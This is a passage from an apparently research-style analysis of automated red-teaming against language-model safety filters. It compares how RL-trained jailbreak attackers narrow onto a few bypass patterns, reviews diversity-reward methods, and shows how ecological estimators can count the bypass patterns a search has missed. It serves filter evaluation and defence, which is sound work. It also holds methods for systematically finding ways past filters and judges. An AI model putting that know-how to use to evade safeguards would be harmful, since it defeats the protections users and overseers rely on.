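The frozen arm lost half its variety within 12 iterations, faster than either of the other arms. If defender adaptation were the main cause of the narrowing, the frozen arm should have kept the most variety. This is the most useful result for anyone evaluating a fixed filter, because it means attacks can narrow even when the filter doesn't adapt.

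The gap between the frozen and co-trained arms was 0.395 at iteration 12, with a 95 percent interval from 0.270 to 0.520. At iteration 24 it was 0.033, and the interval included zero. Tava concludes that defender updates delayed narrowing by about six iterations but did not prevent it.

However, the six-iteration delay depends on one slow run. In the three earlier runs, which also had co-trained defenders, Tava found that ADR first fell below 0.75 at updates 12, 10 and 11. Averaged over all four co-trained runs, the delay relative to the frozen arm is about two iterations.

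The frozen arm's ADR was still unusually low at iteration 12. It was 0.50, three standard deviations below the mean of the four co-trained runs (0.70, 0.76, 0.70 and 0.89). Four runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Allowing for that, a fifth co-trained run would fall at least this far from the mean about 8 percent of the time. Updating the defender probably slowed the narrowing, but we don't know by how much.

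All three earlier runs ended above the frozen arm's 0.52, which also weakens the claim that both kinds of defender lead to the same level. Co-training may still have a small lasting benefit.

Slower learning doesn't seem to explain the whole early gap. Among checkpoints where 40 to 50 percent of attacks succeeded, ADR averaged 0.68 in the frozen arm and 0.93 in the co-trained arm, though each average covers at most four checkpoints.

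The co-trained defender was also a weak opponent. Each of its updates took only about 12 optimizer steps, on at most 64 successful attacks and 32 harmless requests. From the eighth round on, it favoured the desired response in every training pair that Tava checked. Yet between 57 and 65 percent of new attacks succeeded against it in the last four iterations, similar to the 51 to 67 percent against the frozen defender. The arm therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a defender keeps up with its attacker.

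### Measuring the success edge

Tava measured the success edge in two ways. The first used embeddings to match each attack to the most similar attack on the same request in the previous iteration. Over iterations 2 to 12, attacks whose match had succeeded then succeeded more often than the others, by 13 to 14 percentage points in all three arms. Over iterations 13 to 24, the difference was 10 to 14 points. Each comparison was within one request and one iteration, so the difference can't arise just because some requests are easier than others.

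If defender updates had blocked whatever had just worked, this advantage should have shrunk after each update. In the co-trained arm, it was 1.4 points larger after an update than between updates, with an interval from −2.6 to 5.3 points. A large drop is therefore unlikely, which is consistent with a weak defender.

The second measure compares attacks that begin with the most common four-word opening with all other attacks. In the frozen arm, where this opening came to cover 80 to 92 percent of attacks, the success rates were as follows:

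| Frozen arm | With the common opening | Without it | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterations 7–12 | 31% | 26% | 5 points |
| Iterations 19–24 | 60% | 47% | 13 points |

Attacks without the opening almost disappeared, even though nearly half of them still worked. They succeeded less often than attacks with it, so their average advantage was negative in several late iterations, between −0.09 and −0.16.

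The success rate of these alternatives also rose, from 26 to 47 percent. The defender and the judge stayed the same, so the rise must come from changes in what the attacker wrote. The attacker improved at both kinds of attack, and the common opening's advantage over the alternatives also grew, so training may have produced some of that advantage. The simple model, in which each pattern has a fixed success rate, leaves this out, and an evaluator who measures the advantage only at the end of a run may overestimate how large it was at the start.

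### Whether rewards amplify the edge

Tava's first evidence for reward reinforcement is that successful attacks were closer together than all valid attacks on the same requests. This was true in all 72 updates of the three earlier runs and in the three new arms, where the average distance between successful attacks was 70 to 93 percent of the average for all attacks.

The 72 updates come from only three attackers, each of which changed gradually, so they are not independent confirmations. If success depends at all on an attack's content, successful attacks will tend to resemble one another even if the attacker never learns from them. The difference was already present at the first iteration, when the attacker was untrained. This result supports the success edge, but reinforcement also requires the next batch to move towards the successes.

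The difference is large enough that it could account for the narrowing. If every batch in the frozen arm had been only as varied as the previous batch's successes, variety would have fallen by 8 to 21 percent per iteration. ADR fell by an average of about 6 percent per iteration over the first 12, so a partial move towards the successes in each update would be enough. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different requests.

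Direct evidence that batches move in this way is mixed. Tava checked whether strategy families that were overrepresented among the successes became more common in the next iteration. In the three new arms, the correlations were 0.65, 0.49 and 0.30. A finer comparison in the earlier runs, made separately for each request and update, gave only 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01. With 16 attacks per request, the samples may have been too small to show a real relation. The family labels may also be too broad to capture what the attacker was learning.

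In the co-trained arm, attacks with the common opening had a clearly positive average training advantage over iterations 9 to 14, while the average for the others was only slightly negative. Later, the average was near zero for attacks with the opening and clearly negative for the others. The same preference for the opening could produce both patterns, so the change may not reflect two stages of learning. GRPO's advantages add up to zero within each group, so the averages depend on how common the opening is. When 10 percent of attacks use it, an average of +0.20 for those attacks requires only about −0.02 for the rest. At 85 percent, an average of −0.15 for the rest requires only about +0.03 for attacks with the opening.

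Tava could also examine a more specific explanation, that the attacker was copying isolated lucky successes. A lone success in a group of 16 gets a very large advantage. Groups with a single success supplied between 45 and 66 percent of all positive advantage in the first three updates of the earlier runs, but less than 8 percent in the last three, when ADR was still falling. Lone successes may have influenced the early choice of pattern, but they can't have sustained the later narrowing.

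### The row cap, large updates and attack length

Of the possible causes, the row cap is the easiest to dismiss. The selected attacks were 98 to 101 percent as varied as all valid attacks on the same requests. In the earlier runs, their mix of strategy families differed from that of all eligible attacks by an average of 1.6 percentage points.

The arm with half the learning rate is the main test of update size. The average estimate of the attacker's KL divergence from its starting model stayed at or below 1.2 at every update through iteration 19. The attacker still lost 30 percent of its variety by iteration 24, so narrowing doesn't require large updates.

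Halving the rate may only have slowed training. If so, 24 half-size updates should take the attacker about as far as 12 full-size ones. At iteration 24, the half-rate arm had an ADR of 0.71, which is within the range of 0.70 to 0.89 for the four full-rate co-trained runs at iteration 12. Its success rate was also similar, at 53 percent compared with 50 percent for the co-trained arm at iteration 12.

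The frozen arm did have two extreme updates. Its average KL estimates were 192 and 2,562 in the first two iterations, while almost all other updates in the three arms stayed below 3. This estimate grows very steeply when the attacker makes a token much less likely than the starting model does. In a batch of roughly 25,000 tokens, a single token that had become tens of millions of times less likely could produce an average of 2,562. The frozen arm's ADR was still 1.07 after both updates, so they did not immediately make its attacks more alike. They could still have led the attacker towards a pattern that later took over quickly, so the frozen defender is not the only possible cause of the arm's early narrowing.

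Longer texts explain less of the fall in ADR in the frozen and co-trained arms than in the arm with half the learning rate. Adjusting for length raised the final ADR from 0.52 to 0.57 in the frozen arm and from 0.55 to 0.68 in the co-trained arm. The frozen arm's adjusted interval, 0.50 to 0.66, was still far below 1. The common opening also became more frequent, which supports real narrowing because counting openings doesn't use embeddings or depend on length.

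### What a single frozen run can establish

Having only one run per arm is a serious weakness when estimating how much faster attacks narrow against a frozen defender. It matters less for the claim that a search can narrow while other attacks still work, because one clear case shows that this is possible. Establishing how often this happens against other filters would take many more cases.

That case depends on the judge. Suppose attacks with and without the common opening truly succeeded equally often, and the judge made errors only on those with it. To produce the late edge of 13 points, the judge would have to accept about 25 percent of the failed attacks with that opening. That seems unlikely, though nobody has checked. But the early edge of 5 points would require it to accept only about 7 percent of them, which a classifier could plausibly do, for example by labelling a vague crime story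 as usable instructions. Once training had started to favour the opening, practice with it might have produced the rest of the late edge.

In this scenario, the attacker would have concentrated on an error of the judge, and we would learn little about the defender from the pattern it used most. The alternatives would still get past the defender, because in the example the judge errs only on attacks with the common opening. If the judge also erred on the other attacks, the true success rate of the alternatives would be below 47 percent, but it would take a great many errors to bring that rate close to zero.

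A harder problem is that attacks with different openings may exploit the same weakness. Two strategy families alternated in the lead in the frozen arm, which suggests that at least two broad kinds of attack still worked, but both could depend on the same error by the defender. The run provides fairly convincing evidence that the attacker stopped using attacks that still worked, but much weaker evidence of how many separate errors the defender had.

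### Why Self-RedTeam kept its variety

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* reports a more hopeful result for co-training. In its method, Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both attacker and defender, and each role writes reasoning that the other cannot see. An attacker trained alone against a fixed defender used one strategy for 86 percent of its attacks, while no strategy exceeded 30 percent in self-play. The effective number of strategies, calculated here from entropy, was 1.9 for the lone attacker and 4.6 for self-play.

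Both this work and Tava's found strong narrowing against a fixed defender. They differ on whether a defender that learns prevents the narrowing or only delays it.

Training length could explain the difference. If Tava had stopped at iteration 12, co-training would have seemed to preserve nearly all the attacker's variety. The Self-RedTeam runs lasted up to 200 steps, and the self-play attacker might have narrowed later. But in curves averaged over three runs, its variety stayed high throughout, while the lone attacker's fell steadily. If self-play only delays the narrowing, the delay must be long compared with the time the lone attacker took to collapse. Continuing the same runs for another few hundred steps would be a simple test.

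The choice of measure probably matters too. Self-RedTeam's embedding measure appears to compare attacks on different requests, so it partly reflects how varied the requests are. The strategy labels mostly avoid this problem and show an even larger difference between the two attackers. In Tava's experiment, rough family labels show the opposite pattern, with one family clearly leading in the co-trained arm and two alternating in the frozen arm. Changing the measure alone would therefore not reconcile the two results.

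But the Self-RedTeam labels cover failed attacks as well as successful ones. By the end of self-play, the defender gave harmless answers almost every time, so most of the varied attacks probably failed. An attacker that seldom succeeds is seldom rewarded for repeating any one pattern. Testing whether self-play found more ways past the defender would require counting strategies among only the successful attacks, ideally after running both attackers against the same frozen defender.

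The algorithms also differ. Self-RedTeam uses REINFORCE++, which normalises rewards across a whole batch instead of within a group of attacks on one request. Its attacker also earns rewards for keeping to the original request and for getting the defender to refuse harmless requests. The lone attacker used the same algorithm and still collapsed, so the algorithm does not preserve variety by itself, though it might in combination with a defender that learns.

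Training the defender in self-play also changes the attacker, because both roles share one set of weights, and this may keep the attacker from specialising. The hidden reasoning seems to matter as well, because self-play without it produced the least varied attacks. That result is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that co-evolution drives the variety, "rather than any particular training ingredient". An experiment could separate the effect of the shared weights from that of a changing defender by continuing to train the shared model in both roles, but testing its attacks on a frozen copy of the original defender. If the attacks stayed varied, the shared weights would be a likely reason.

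The strength of the defender seems to me the most plausible explanation for the disagreement. Self-RedTeam's defender learned to stop most attacks, so a leading pattern may have stopped succeeding more often than the others before it could take over. Tava's defender never caught up. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes similar behaviour in larger-scale self-play, where one attacker trains against several defenders at once. The attacker finds strategies, the defenders patch them and the attacker moves on. An attacker like this could use many strategies over a whole run but only a few at any given moment, so a snapshot and a complete record could lead to opposite conclusions.

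AdvGRPO fits this explanation less well. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained separate attacker and defender models, and the defender became much harder to attack, yet they report that attack diversity tends to collapse in co-training. But their controlled measurements of variety come from attackers trained against a fixed GPT-4.1. They also updated the two models in alternating blocks of ten steps, which may have given the attacker time to settle on a few attacks before the defender responded. Varying the strength and frequency of defender updates in one experiment would be more informative than comparing these three systems, which differ in too many other ways.

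### Controls that would decide

The easiest control requires no new training. An evaluator can have a second judge score the stored attacks and answers from the frozen arm, then send the same attacks to another defender. The original judge should also score the new answers, so that each comparison changes only the judge or only the defender.

| Result | Most likely source of the success edge |
|---|---|
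| The edge disappears with the second judge | The first judge's preferences |
| It remains with the second judge but disappears on another defender | A weakness of the original defender |
| It remains in both tests | The way the attacks are written, or a weakness that both defenders share |

Two judges can make the same mistake, so human reviewers should also check a sample. If judge errors caused the whole early edge of 5 points, about 16 percent of the recorded successes with the common opening would be false. A sample of 200 successes from each group would then include about 32 false ones with the opening and almost none without it, a difference that would be hard to miss.

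With a standalone filter, the evaluator can also compare how often it passes attacks with the common opening and how often it passes other attacks. If it passes those with the common opening no more often, the opening's advantage doesn't come from the filter.

One simple way to test reinforcement directly is to shuffle the success flags among the 16 attacks in each group. The attacker then receives the same number of rewards, but they no longer depend on what it wrote. If its attacks narrow just as much, something in the training procedure other than success must be responsible. If they stay varied, the link between success and reward is probably necessary for the narrowing.

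A second version adds a reward for attacks that differ from others on the same request. Bullwinkel's group also recommend a reward based on strategy, because controlling the entropy of individual tokens had not restored variety in their attackers. If variety rose while the success rate stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the original attacker had missed usable attacks, though someone would still have to check that the new attacks differ in more than wording. If success fell sharply, the result would be ambiguous, because the filter may have few other weaknesses or the attacker may need more training to exploit them.

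In both versions, the evaluator should record the probability of a fixed set of attacks before and after each update, and recompute ADR with a second encoder.

Repeating the arms with new seeds takes the most compute. If runs vary as much as the four co-trained runs did at iteration 12, four runs per arm would probably be enough to confirm an early gap of 0.27 between the co-trained average and the frozen arm. Detecting a lasting gap of 0.05 at iteration 24 would take about nine runs per arm. Even if that gap were zero, the frozen runs would provide the missing test of whether separate runs converge.

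## Searching for missed patterns and estimating how many remain

An attacker rewarded only for success has little incentive to keep using a weaker bypass pattern once it has found a better one. An evaluator can look for other patterns by changing the reward, then estimate how many the new search still misses.

Kwon and colleagues compared several such changes with an attacker trained only for success, using PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO. Each method produced 1,024 attacks on the same small defender, and the table gives averages over three trials. The cluster counts partly reflect topics, so they are only a rough guide.

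| Method | What the attacker aims for | Success rate | Clusters of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Success | 91.7% | 3 |
| PPO with a novelty reward | Success and distance from earlier attacks | 36.8% | 4 |
| Rainbow Teaming | A strong attack for each style and topic | 66.1% | 33 |
| Basic GFlowNet | Attacks in proportion to their reward | 93.8% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | The same, with steadier training | 92.6% | 134 |

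### Rewards for new attacks

Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, added a novelty reward to success. The attacker earns more for an attack whose embedding is far from those of attacks it has already written. In simplified form, the total reward is

success + *w* × (distance from earlier attacks),

where *w* sets how much novelty counts. Take the earlier example in which one pattern succeeds 60 percent of the time and the others 47 percent. Switching to another pattern pays only if its extra distance, multiplied by *w*, is more than 0.13. If *w* is too small, the attacker never switches. If it is too large, strange attacks that fail can earn more than familiar ones that succeed.

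In Kwon's test, the novelty reward lowered the success rate by 55 points and added one cluster. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) also tried a novelty reward in *Active Attacks*, against four small defenders. Against one defender, an average of 67 percent of the attacks succeeded, with a standard deviation of 47 points across three seeds. Two runs near 100 percent and one near zero would give almost exactly these figures. So a novelty reward may sometimes lower the average by making a whole run fail, which the average alone doesn't show.

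An attacker that chooses its own requests can also earn the novelty reward just by changing the topic. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) prevents this by giving the attacker a request and rewarding it for attempts that differ from its earlier ones. The method removes the topic from the embeddings before measuring similarity. Song and colleagues' method, CoFiBreak, combines a similar reward with one for using neglected strategies.

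Song's group measured how much such diversity rewards reduce attack success by training variants of CoFiBreak and testing each with five attacks on each of 30 requests. In the standard version, 67 percent of attacks succeeded. When failed attacks could earn the rewards too, the average distance between attacks rose from 0.26 to 0.32, but only 41 percent succeeded. Increasing the weight of the rewards also reduced the number of requests on which at least one attack succeeded, from all 30 at about a third of the standard weight to 28 at the standard weight and 22 at about twice that weight.

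Dropping a diversity reward didn't always raise the attacker's success rate. Without the reward for neglected strategies, the rate fell from 67 to 57 percent (from 100 to 86 of 150 attacks). The drop could be partly chance, but varied attacks may also have given the attacker more to learn from.

Diversity rewards can also make training unstable. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* tested a reward for writing attacks unlike a reference set from the untrained model. In one setting, the attacker succeeded slightly less often on the kinds of harm used in training but more often on other kinds. Its successful attacks were also more varied than the untrained model's. In another setting, with a different target model and three passes through the data instead of one, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded. Each result comes from a single run.

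Besides being unstable, this reward compares new attacks with the reference set but not with one another, so an attacker could earn it by repeating a single pattern that the set lacks.

### How many more strategies CoFiBreak found

CoFiBreak provides the best evidence that a diversity reward can widen a search with little loss of success. Against the defender it trained on, 83 percent of its attacks on AdvBench requests succeeded, compared with 77 percent for SEMA, the strongest existing attacker in the comparison. On HarmBench, another standard list of requests, CoFiBreak was slightly behind, at 69 percent to 71.

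Song's group then sent both attackers' HarmBench attacks unchanged to three commercial models and labelled the successful ones using the dictionary of 397 strategies. At equal numbers of successes, CoFiBreak used 1.9 times as many strategies as SEMA on GPT-5-mini, 1.6 times as many on Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 times as many on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ten most common strategies made up only 47 to 55 percent of all uses on each model, and the rest were spread across many less common strategies.

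I read these ratios as an upper estimate of how many more bypass patterns CoFiBreak found. One conversation can have several labels, and each counts as a strategy found. The training reward also lets the attacker add a neglected strategy to one message while keeping the strategy that already works, so some of the added strategies may not have helped the attack succeed. To check this, an evaluator could remove the messages that contain a rare strategy and see whether the attack still works.

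### Archives and their limits

An archive stores each kind of attack separately, so a successful kind cannot crowd out the others. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid with one cell for each combination of style and topic. A language model writes variations on stored attacks, and a new attack replaces the one in its cell only if it is stronger. The goal is a strong attack in every cell, so a style that succeeds 60 percent of the time doesn't displace one that succeeds 47 percent of the time.

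In Kwon's comparison, this method produced eleven times as many clusters as PPO, but its success rate was 26 points lower. Kwon and colleagues attribute the weaker attacks to the model that writes them, which is not trained and relies on its ability to follow instructions.

The grid also limits what the search can report. A bypass pattern that matches none of the listed styles has no cell of its own, so the evaluator may never see it. Counting filled cells can also overstate the number of separate errors, because attacks in ten cells may all depend on the same mistake by the filter. A full archive shows only that the filter passes attacks in every listed style, not how many separate errors it makes.

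### Sampling in proportion to reward

In Kwon's comparison, training with GFlowNets barely reduced the attacker's success, but the basic version still found only 18 clusters. Its training objective requires an estimate of the total reward of all possible texts. This total is hard to estimate, and a poor estimate can make the attacker converge on a few attacks.

Stable-GFlowNet avoids this estimate by comparing attacks in pairs. If the attacker writes two attacks with probabilities *p₁* and *p₂*, and they earn rewards *r₁* and *r₂*, the loss for the pair is

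[ln(*p₁* / *p₂*) − ln(*r₁* / *r₂*)]².

If one attack earns twice the reward of another, the loss is zero only when the attacker writes the first twice as often as the second. The total reward cancels out, so the attacker never has to estimate it.

This objective accounts for only part of the improvement. When the target included the starting model's probability as a factor, a standard GFlowNet found 14 clusters. Replacing that factor with the fluency threshold raised the number to 67. The pairwise loss raised it to 108, and ignoring pairs with nearly equal rewards raised it to 121.

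Kwon and colleagues prove that the average loss is zero only if the attacker matches the target exactly, provided that every text has some chance of appearing. A loss close to zero is much weaker evidence of a match. Suppose patterns A and B should each make up half the attacks, but the attacker writes B only once in 100,000 attempts. Almost every pair then consists of two A attacks, so the average loss is 2 × 0.00001 × [ln(100,000)]², or about 0.003, although half the target is missing. Storing past successes and mixing them into training helps preserve patterns, but only those the attacker has found at least once.

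### Making the found patterns stop paying

Active Attacks, a method from Yun and colleagues, changes the defender but not the reward formula. A GFlowNet attacker collects successful attacks for a set number of steps. Yun's group then trains the defender to refuse those attacks, resets the attacker to its starting weights and empties its store of past attacks. Attacks that worked before now get little reward, so the attacker has to search for different ones. After five rounds, the group trains a final attacker on the successful attacks from every round.

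An evaluator can use this method on a fixed filter by updating only a copy. All the attacks then need to be tested on the original, because training may give the copy new errors. In Yun's experiments, 89 percent of the final attacker's attacks succeeded against the original defenders, averaged over four models, compared with 97 percent for a GFlowNet attacker without the updates. The method added about 6 percent to the training time.

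In Tava's co-trained arm, by contrast, the attacks narrowed even though the defender kept learning. That defender never caught up with the attacker, which kept its learned attack patterns between rounds. Active Attacks trains the defender on a much larger share of the successful attacks and also resets the attacker, which may explain the different result. Running Active Attacks once with only the resets and once with only the defender updates would show how much each contributes.

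To compare what different searches had found, Yun's group trained one copy of a defender on each method's attacks, then attacked each copy with the other methods. With one defender, 31.28 percent of the attacks from Active Attacks got past the copy trained on the plain GFlowNet's attacks, while only 0.07 percent of the plain GFlowNet's attacks got past the copy trained on those from Active Attacks. The paper highlights the ratio of these figures, about 440, but a small change in the lower figure would change the ratio greatly. The 31.28 percent also had a standard deviation of 26 points across three seeds. Averaged over the four defenders, the figures were 28 and 0.24 percent, a ratio of about 120. Active Attacks had the higher success rate in this comparison for all four defenders, so the plain GFlowNet probably did miss attacks that Active Attacks found.

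### More topics or more bypass patterns

Yun and colleagues also report that Active Attacks reached 6 of 11 hazard categories, while each earlier method's attacks stayed in one. They support this with six example attacks per method, all against a 1.5-billion-parameter defender. One of the Active Attacks examples is an ordinary medical question about treating tetanus, which the judge classified as specialised advice. At least one of the six categories may therefore have been counted only because the judge was too strict.

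They provide broader evidence with a measure called categorical distance. It is 0 for two attacks in the same hazard category and 1 otherwise, so its average is the share of pairs that differ in category. Earlier methods scored fairly well on ordinary embedding distance but poorly on this measure.

However, hazard categories, like the earlier topic clusters, describe the content requested, so their number is a poor estimate of how many bypass patterns exist. Most of the published examples are short, undisguised questions. If the defender answers them because its refusal training is weak, all six categories could result from one error. To count bypass patterns, an evaluator should keep the requests fixed and compare only how the attacks present them.

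### Estimating the share of unseen patterns

Any search may miss some patterns. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied their methods to fuzzing, in which a program feeds large numbers of generated inputs to software to find faults. Each input corresponds to an animal in the survey, and each distinct behaviour of the software corresponds to a species. For attacks on a filter, each successful attack would correspond to an animal and each bypass pattern to a species.

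Suppose an attacker has produced *n* = 200 successes in *S* = 9 patterns. Let *f₁* be the number of patterns that occur exactly once and *f₂* the number that occur exactly twice, here 3 and 2. The Good-Turing estimate of the unseen share is

*f₁* / *n* = 3 / 200 = 1.5 percent.

This is the estimated probability that the attacker's next success belongs to a pattern not yet seen. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) calls the same quantity the discovery probability.

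Removing one success at a time from the 200 shows why the estimate works. A success's pattern is missing from the other 199 only if that success is its only example. This is true of 3 of the 200 successes, so about 1.5 percent of successes would have added a new pattern to a sample of the other 199.

The same argument can be written exactly. If pattern *i* has probability *pᵢ* among the attacker's successes, the expected unseen share after *n* draws is

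Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ.

In a sample of *n* + 1, pattern *i* occurs exactly once with probability (*n* + 1)*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ. Adding this up over all patterns and dividing by *n* + 1 gives the same sum. *Forking* (2026) uses this identity to study how often a language model encounters text continuations that were not in its training data. Its estimator tracked changes in novelty closely but underestimated the overall level.

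An estimate from 200 successes is also quite uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which applies Good-Turing to facts in training data, states a guarantee that holds for any set of probabilities. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no larger than

1/*n* + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / *n*).

For 200 successes and 95 percent confidence (γ = 0.05), the error bound is 36 percentage points. It falls to about 5 points for 10,000 successes and 1.6 points for 100,000. The bound covers the worst case, and the actual error is usually much smaller, but an evaluator who needs a firm guarantee needs thousands of successes.

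### Estimating the number of patterns

The Chao1 estimator, which Chao published in 1984, turns the rare patterns into an estimate of the total:

*S* + *f₁*² / (2*f₂*) = 9 + 9/4 = 11.25.

So about two patterns remain unseen, and the search has found 80 percent of the total.

Chao1 estimates a minimum. If the attacker is expected to produce pattern *i* λᵢ times, and the counts vary at random around these values (following a Poisson distribution), then

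- the expected number of unseen patterns is Σ exp(−λᵢ),
- the expected number seen once is Σ λᵢ exp(−λᵢ), and
- twice the expected number seen twice is Σ λᵢ² exp(−λᵢ).

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the square of the second sum is at most the product of the other two. The expected number of unseen patterns is therefore at least *f₁*² / (2*f₂*), where *f₁* and *f₂* are also expected values. The two sides are equal if all patterns are equally common. If some are far rarer than others, the true number is higher than this bound. For example, a pattern that the attacker almost never writes adds one to the unseen patterns but almost nothing to *f₁* or *f₂*.

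*Apodex Discovery* (2026) gives an example from work on training data, where an AI system had to estimate how many useful documents a source contained. The system first estimated 100. Its samples contained 391 different documents, of which 336 occurred once and 51 twice, so Chao1 gives 391 + 336²/(2 × 51), or about 1,498. Nearly every document drawn was new, so most of the source was still unseen.

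An evaluator can test these estimates by continuing the search. In the example with nine patterns, suppose the 2.25 unseen patterns share the 1.5 percent equally, so each accounts for 0.67 percent of successes. Another 200 successes should then reveal about 1.7 of them and reduce the unseen share to about 0.4 percent. If six new patterns appear instead, the estimate of 2.25 was clearly too low.

The estimates are also very sensitive to the judge, because a false success often looks like a new pattern. One false success that forms its own cluster would change the example to ten patterns, four of them seen once, and raise Chao1 from 11 to 14. In the earlier case, where the judge added nine unrelated false successes to 100 real ones in two patterns, no pattern occurs exactly twice, so the usual formula is *S* + *f₁*(*f₁* − 1)/2. This gives 11 + 36 = 47 patterns when there are really two. The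 hand check of the smallest clusters should therefore come before any calculation.

### Comparing the finds of two attackers

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two searches. Ecologists catch some animals, mark them, release them and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose one attacker finds 12 bypass patterns, another finds 10, and 6 are in both sets. The second attacker found half of the first one's patterns. If it also found half of all patterns, there are 20 in total:

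12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together the attackers have found 16, so four remain.

This calculation assumes that a pattern found by one attacker is no more or less likely than any other to be found by the second. This is often false because some patterns are easy for both to find. Suppose a filter has 100 patterns, 10 easy and 90 hard. Each attacker independently finds any easy pattern with probability 0.9 and any hard one with probability 0.02. On average, each finds 10.8 patterns, and 8.1 of these are found by both. The calculation then gives an estimate of about 14 patterns, although the filter has 100.

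Two attackers built on the same starting model are especially likely to find the same easy patterns, which makes the estimate too low. Attackers with different specialities can make it too high. If one mostly writes fiction and the other mostly disguises words, they might find 12 and 10 patterns with only one in common, which would give an estimate of 120 in total. If estimates vary widely between pairs of attackers, that suggests the assumption that they find patterns independently has failed.

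The matching rule also matters because the numbers are small. If the evaluator counts only five patterns in the example as matches, the estimate rises from 20 to 24. With seven matches, it falls to 17. The people who match the patterns should therefore not know which estimate would suit the evaluator.

### Why a collapsed attacker seems to have found everything

Suppose an attacker has narrowed to using two patterns, with 130 successes in one and 70 in the other. No pattern occurs only once, so Good-Turing estimates the unseen share at zero and Chao1 estimates the total at two. Both estimates would be the same even if the filter had two hundred bypass patterns.

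The same happens with the invented filter from the beginning, which has bypass patterns A, B and C. After 50 rounds of training, B and C together make up only about one attack in 4,500. A sample of 200 successful attacks then has a 96 percent chance of containing neither, in which case an evaluator would estimate that the filter has one bypass pattern instead of three.

In Kwon's comparison, the PPO attacker had about 939 successes in an average of three clusters. Even if two of those clusters had only one member each, Good-Turing would put the share of successes belonging to unseen clusters at 0.2 percent, and Chao1 would put the total number of clusters at four. Yet Stable-GFlowNet found 134 clusters on the same defender. Jailbreak-R1 had almost as many clusters as successes, so Good-Turing would put its unseen share near 100 percent. The estimates differ because the attackers sampled so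 differently.

These estimates may all be right about the attacker. The PPO attacker probably would have produced almost nothing new if it had kept writing attacks. But the unseen share of one attacker's successes is not the unseen part of the filter's error region. That share depends on how often the attacker writes each pattern, and the error region includes patterns it never writes.

*Estimating the Number of Stable Configurations for the Generalized Thomson Problem* (2015) makes a similar assumption in another field. It applies Good-Turing to the end points of repeated optimisation runs that look for stable arrangements of points on a sphere, and assumes that a different gradient-based optimiser would not greatly change the estimated probabilities. This assumption is much harder to defend for attacks, since changing only the training objective raised the number of clusters for Kwon's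 attackers from 3 to 134.

### Getting an estimate worth reporting

Good-Turing's guarantee requires independent draws from a fixed distribution. Attacks pooled over a training run don't meet this condition, because the attacker changes with every update. A pattern that was common in the first round and then disappeared would count as well covered, although the final attacker no longer produces it. The evaluator should stop training, draw requests at random and have the saved attacker write independent attacks for them. Doing this at several checkpoints would show whether the unseen share falls because the search has covered more patterns or because the attacker has narrowed.

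Repeating the estimate with a larger KL penalty should also help. If the estimated number of patterns rises with the penalty, the estimate from the narrow attacker was too low. Fewer attacks will succeed at the larger penalty, so the evaluator has to generate more attacks to get the same number of successes.

A more direct test is to run a second, quite different attacker and calculate what share of its successes falls into patterns the first never produced. If the first attacker's estimated unseen share is 1.5 percent but 30 percent of the second attacker's successes are in new patterns, the first estimate is clearly a poor guide to the filter's weaknesses. A low share from the second attacker would be encouraging, though both attackers could still miss the same patterns. People who find attacks by hand would make a particularly useful second sample, since they don't share the attackers'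 starting model.

Published evaluations of language models often report only what a search found. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses six metrics, including the rate of discovery, the number of threat categories covered and the distance from known attacks. None of them estimates how much the search missed. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) sorts known attacks on language models into 2,521 groups and treats that number as a lower bound. It also warns that coverage figures depend on how the categories are drawn. The same is true of Good-Turing and Chao1 estimates.

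Song's group could add such estimates to their results without running any new attacks. Many of their rare strategies probably occurred only once or twice, and publishing how many occurred once and how many occurred twice for each attacker and model would be enough for a first calculation. Because one conversation can contain several strategies, they should count the conversations in which each strategy occurs and use the version of Chao1 that ecologists developed for such counts. This would estimate how many of the 397 labels CoFiBreak could still reach, and an evaluator could compare that estimate with the labels that other attackers had already found.

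## How the filter's errors are arranged and whether other filters share them

Estimates made from successful attacks depend on the attacker that produced them. We can also start from the filter's decision rule, which limits how the filter's errors can be arranged regardless of the attacker. For very simple filters, we can work out the whole error region on paper.

### Filters that add up weighted features

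A linear filter multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results and blocks the input if the sum is above a threshold. Suppose a filter uses only two features, *x* and *y*, and blocks an input when

0.8*x* + 0.6*y* > 3.

A harmful input at (5, 5) has a score of 7, so the attacker must lower it by 4. The shortest way is to move straight towards the boundary, subtracting 3.2 from *x* and 2.4 from *y*, which is a distance of 4. In a direction at an angle θ to this one, the distance is 4 / cos θ, which is longer. The shortest direction is the same for every input that the filter blocks, so attackers that look for the smallest change will all move their inputs in that direction.

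A limit on the number of word changes has a similar effect. Suppose four words in a request add 4, 3, 2 and 1 to its score, and the filter blocks any score of 4 or more. An attacker who can swap only two words for neutral ones must replace the words that add 4 and 3 to get past the filter.

With three swaps, three of the four choices get through, so attackers agree only if the limit is tight. They also have to measure the size of a change in the same way. If they use the sum of the two changes in the first example instead of the straight-line distance, the smallest change that works is to subtract 5 from *x* and leave *y* alone.

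Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* that an attacker who can move *c* times the smallest distance needed to cross a flat boundary can cross it in up to *c*² mutually perpendicular directions (rounded down, and never more than the number of features). At twice the smallest distance there are four such directions, and at ten times there are a hundred. The limit is *c*² because each direction needs a cosine of at least 1/*c* with the most efficient direction, and the squares of these cosines add up to at most 1 when the directions are perpendicular. Any two of these directions have a cosine distance of 1, so they would count as unrelated by that measure even though they all cross the same boundary.

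### Combining several detectors

Many systems use more than one detector, and how they combine the results matters. Suppose one detector fires when *x* is above 1 and another when *y* is above 1. The system can block an input if either detector fires, or only if both do.

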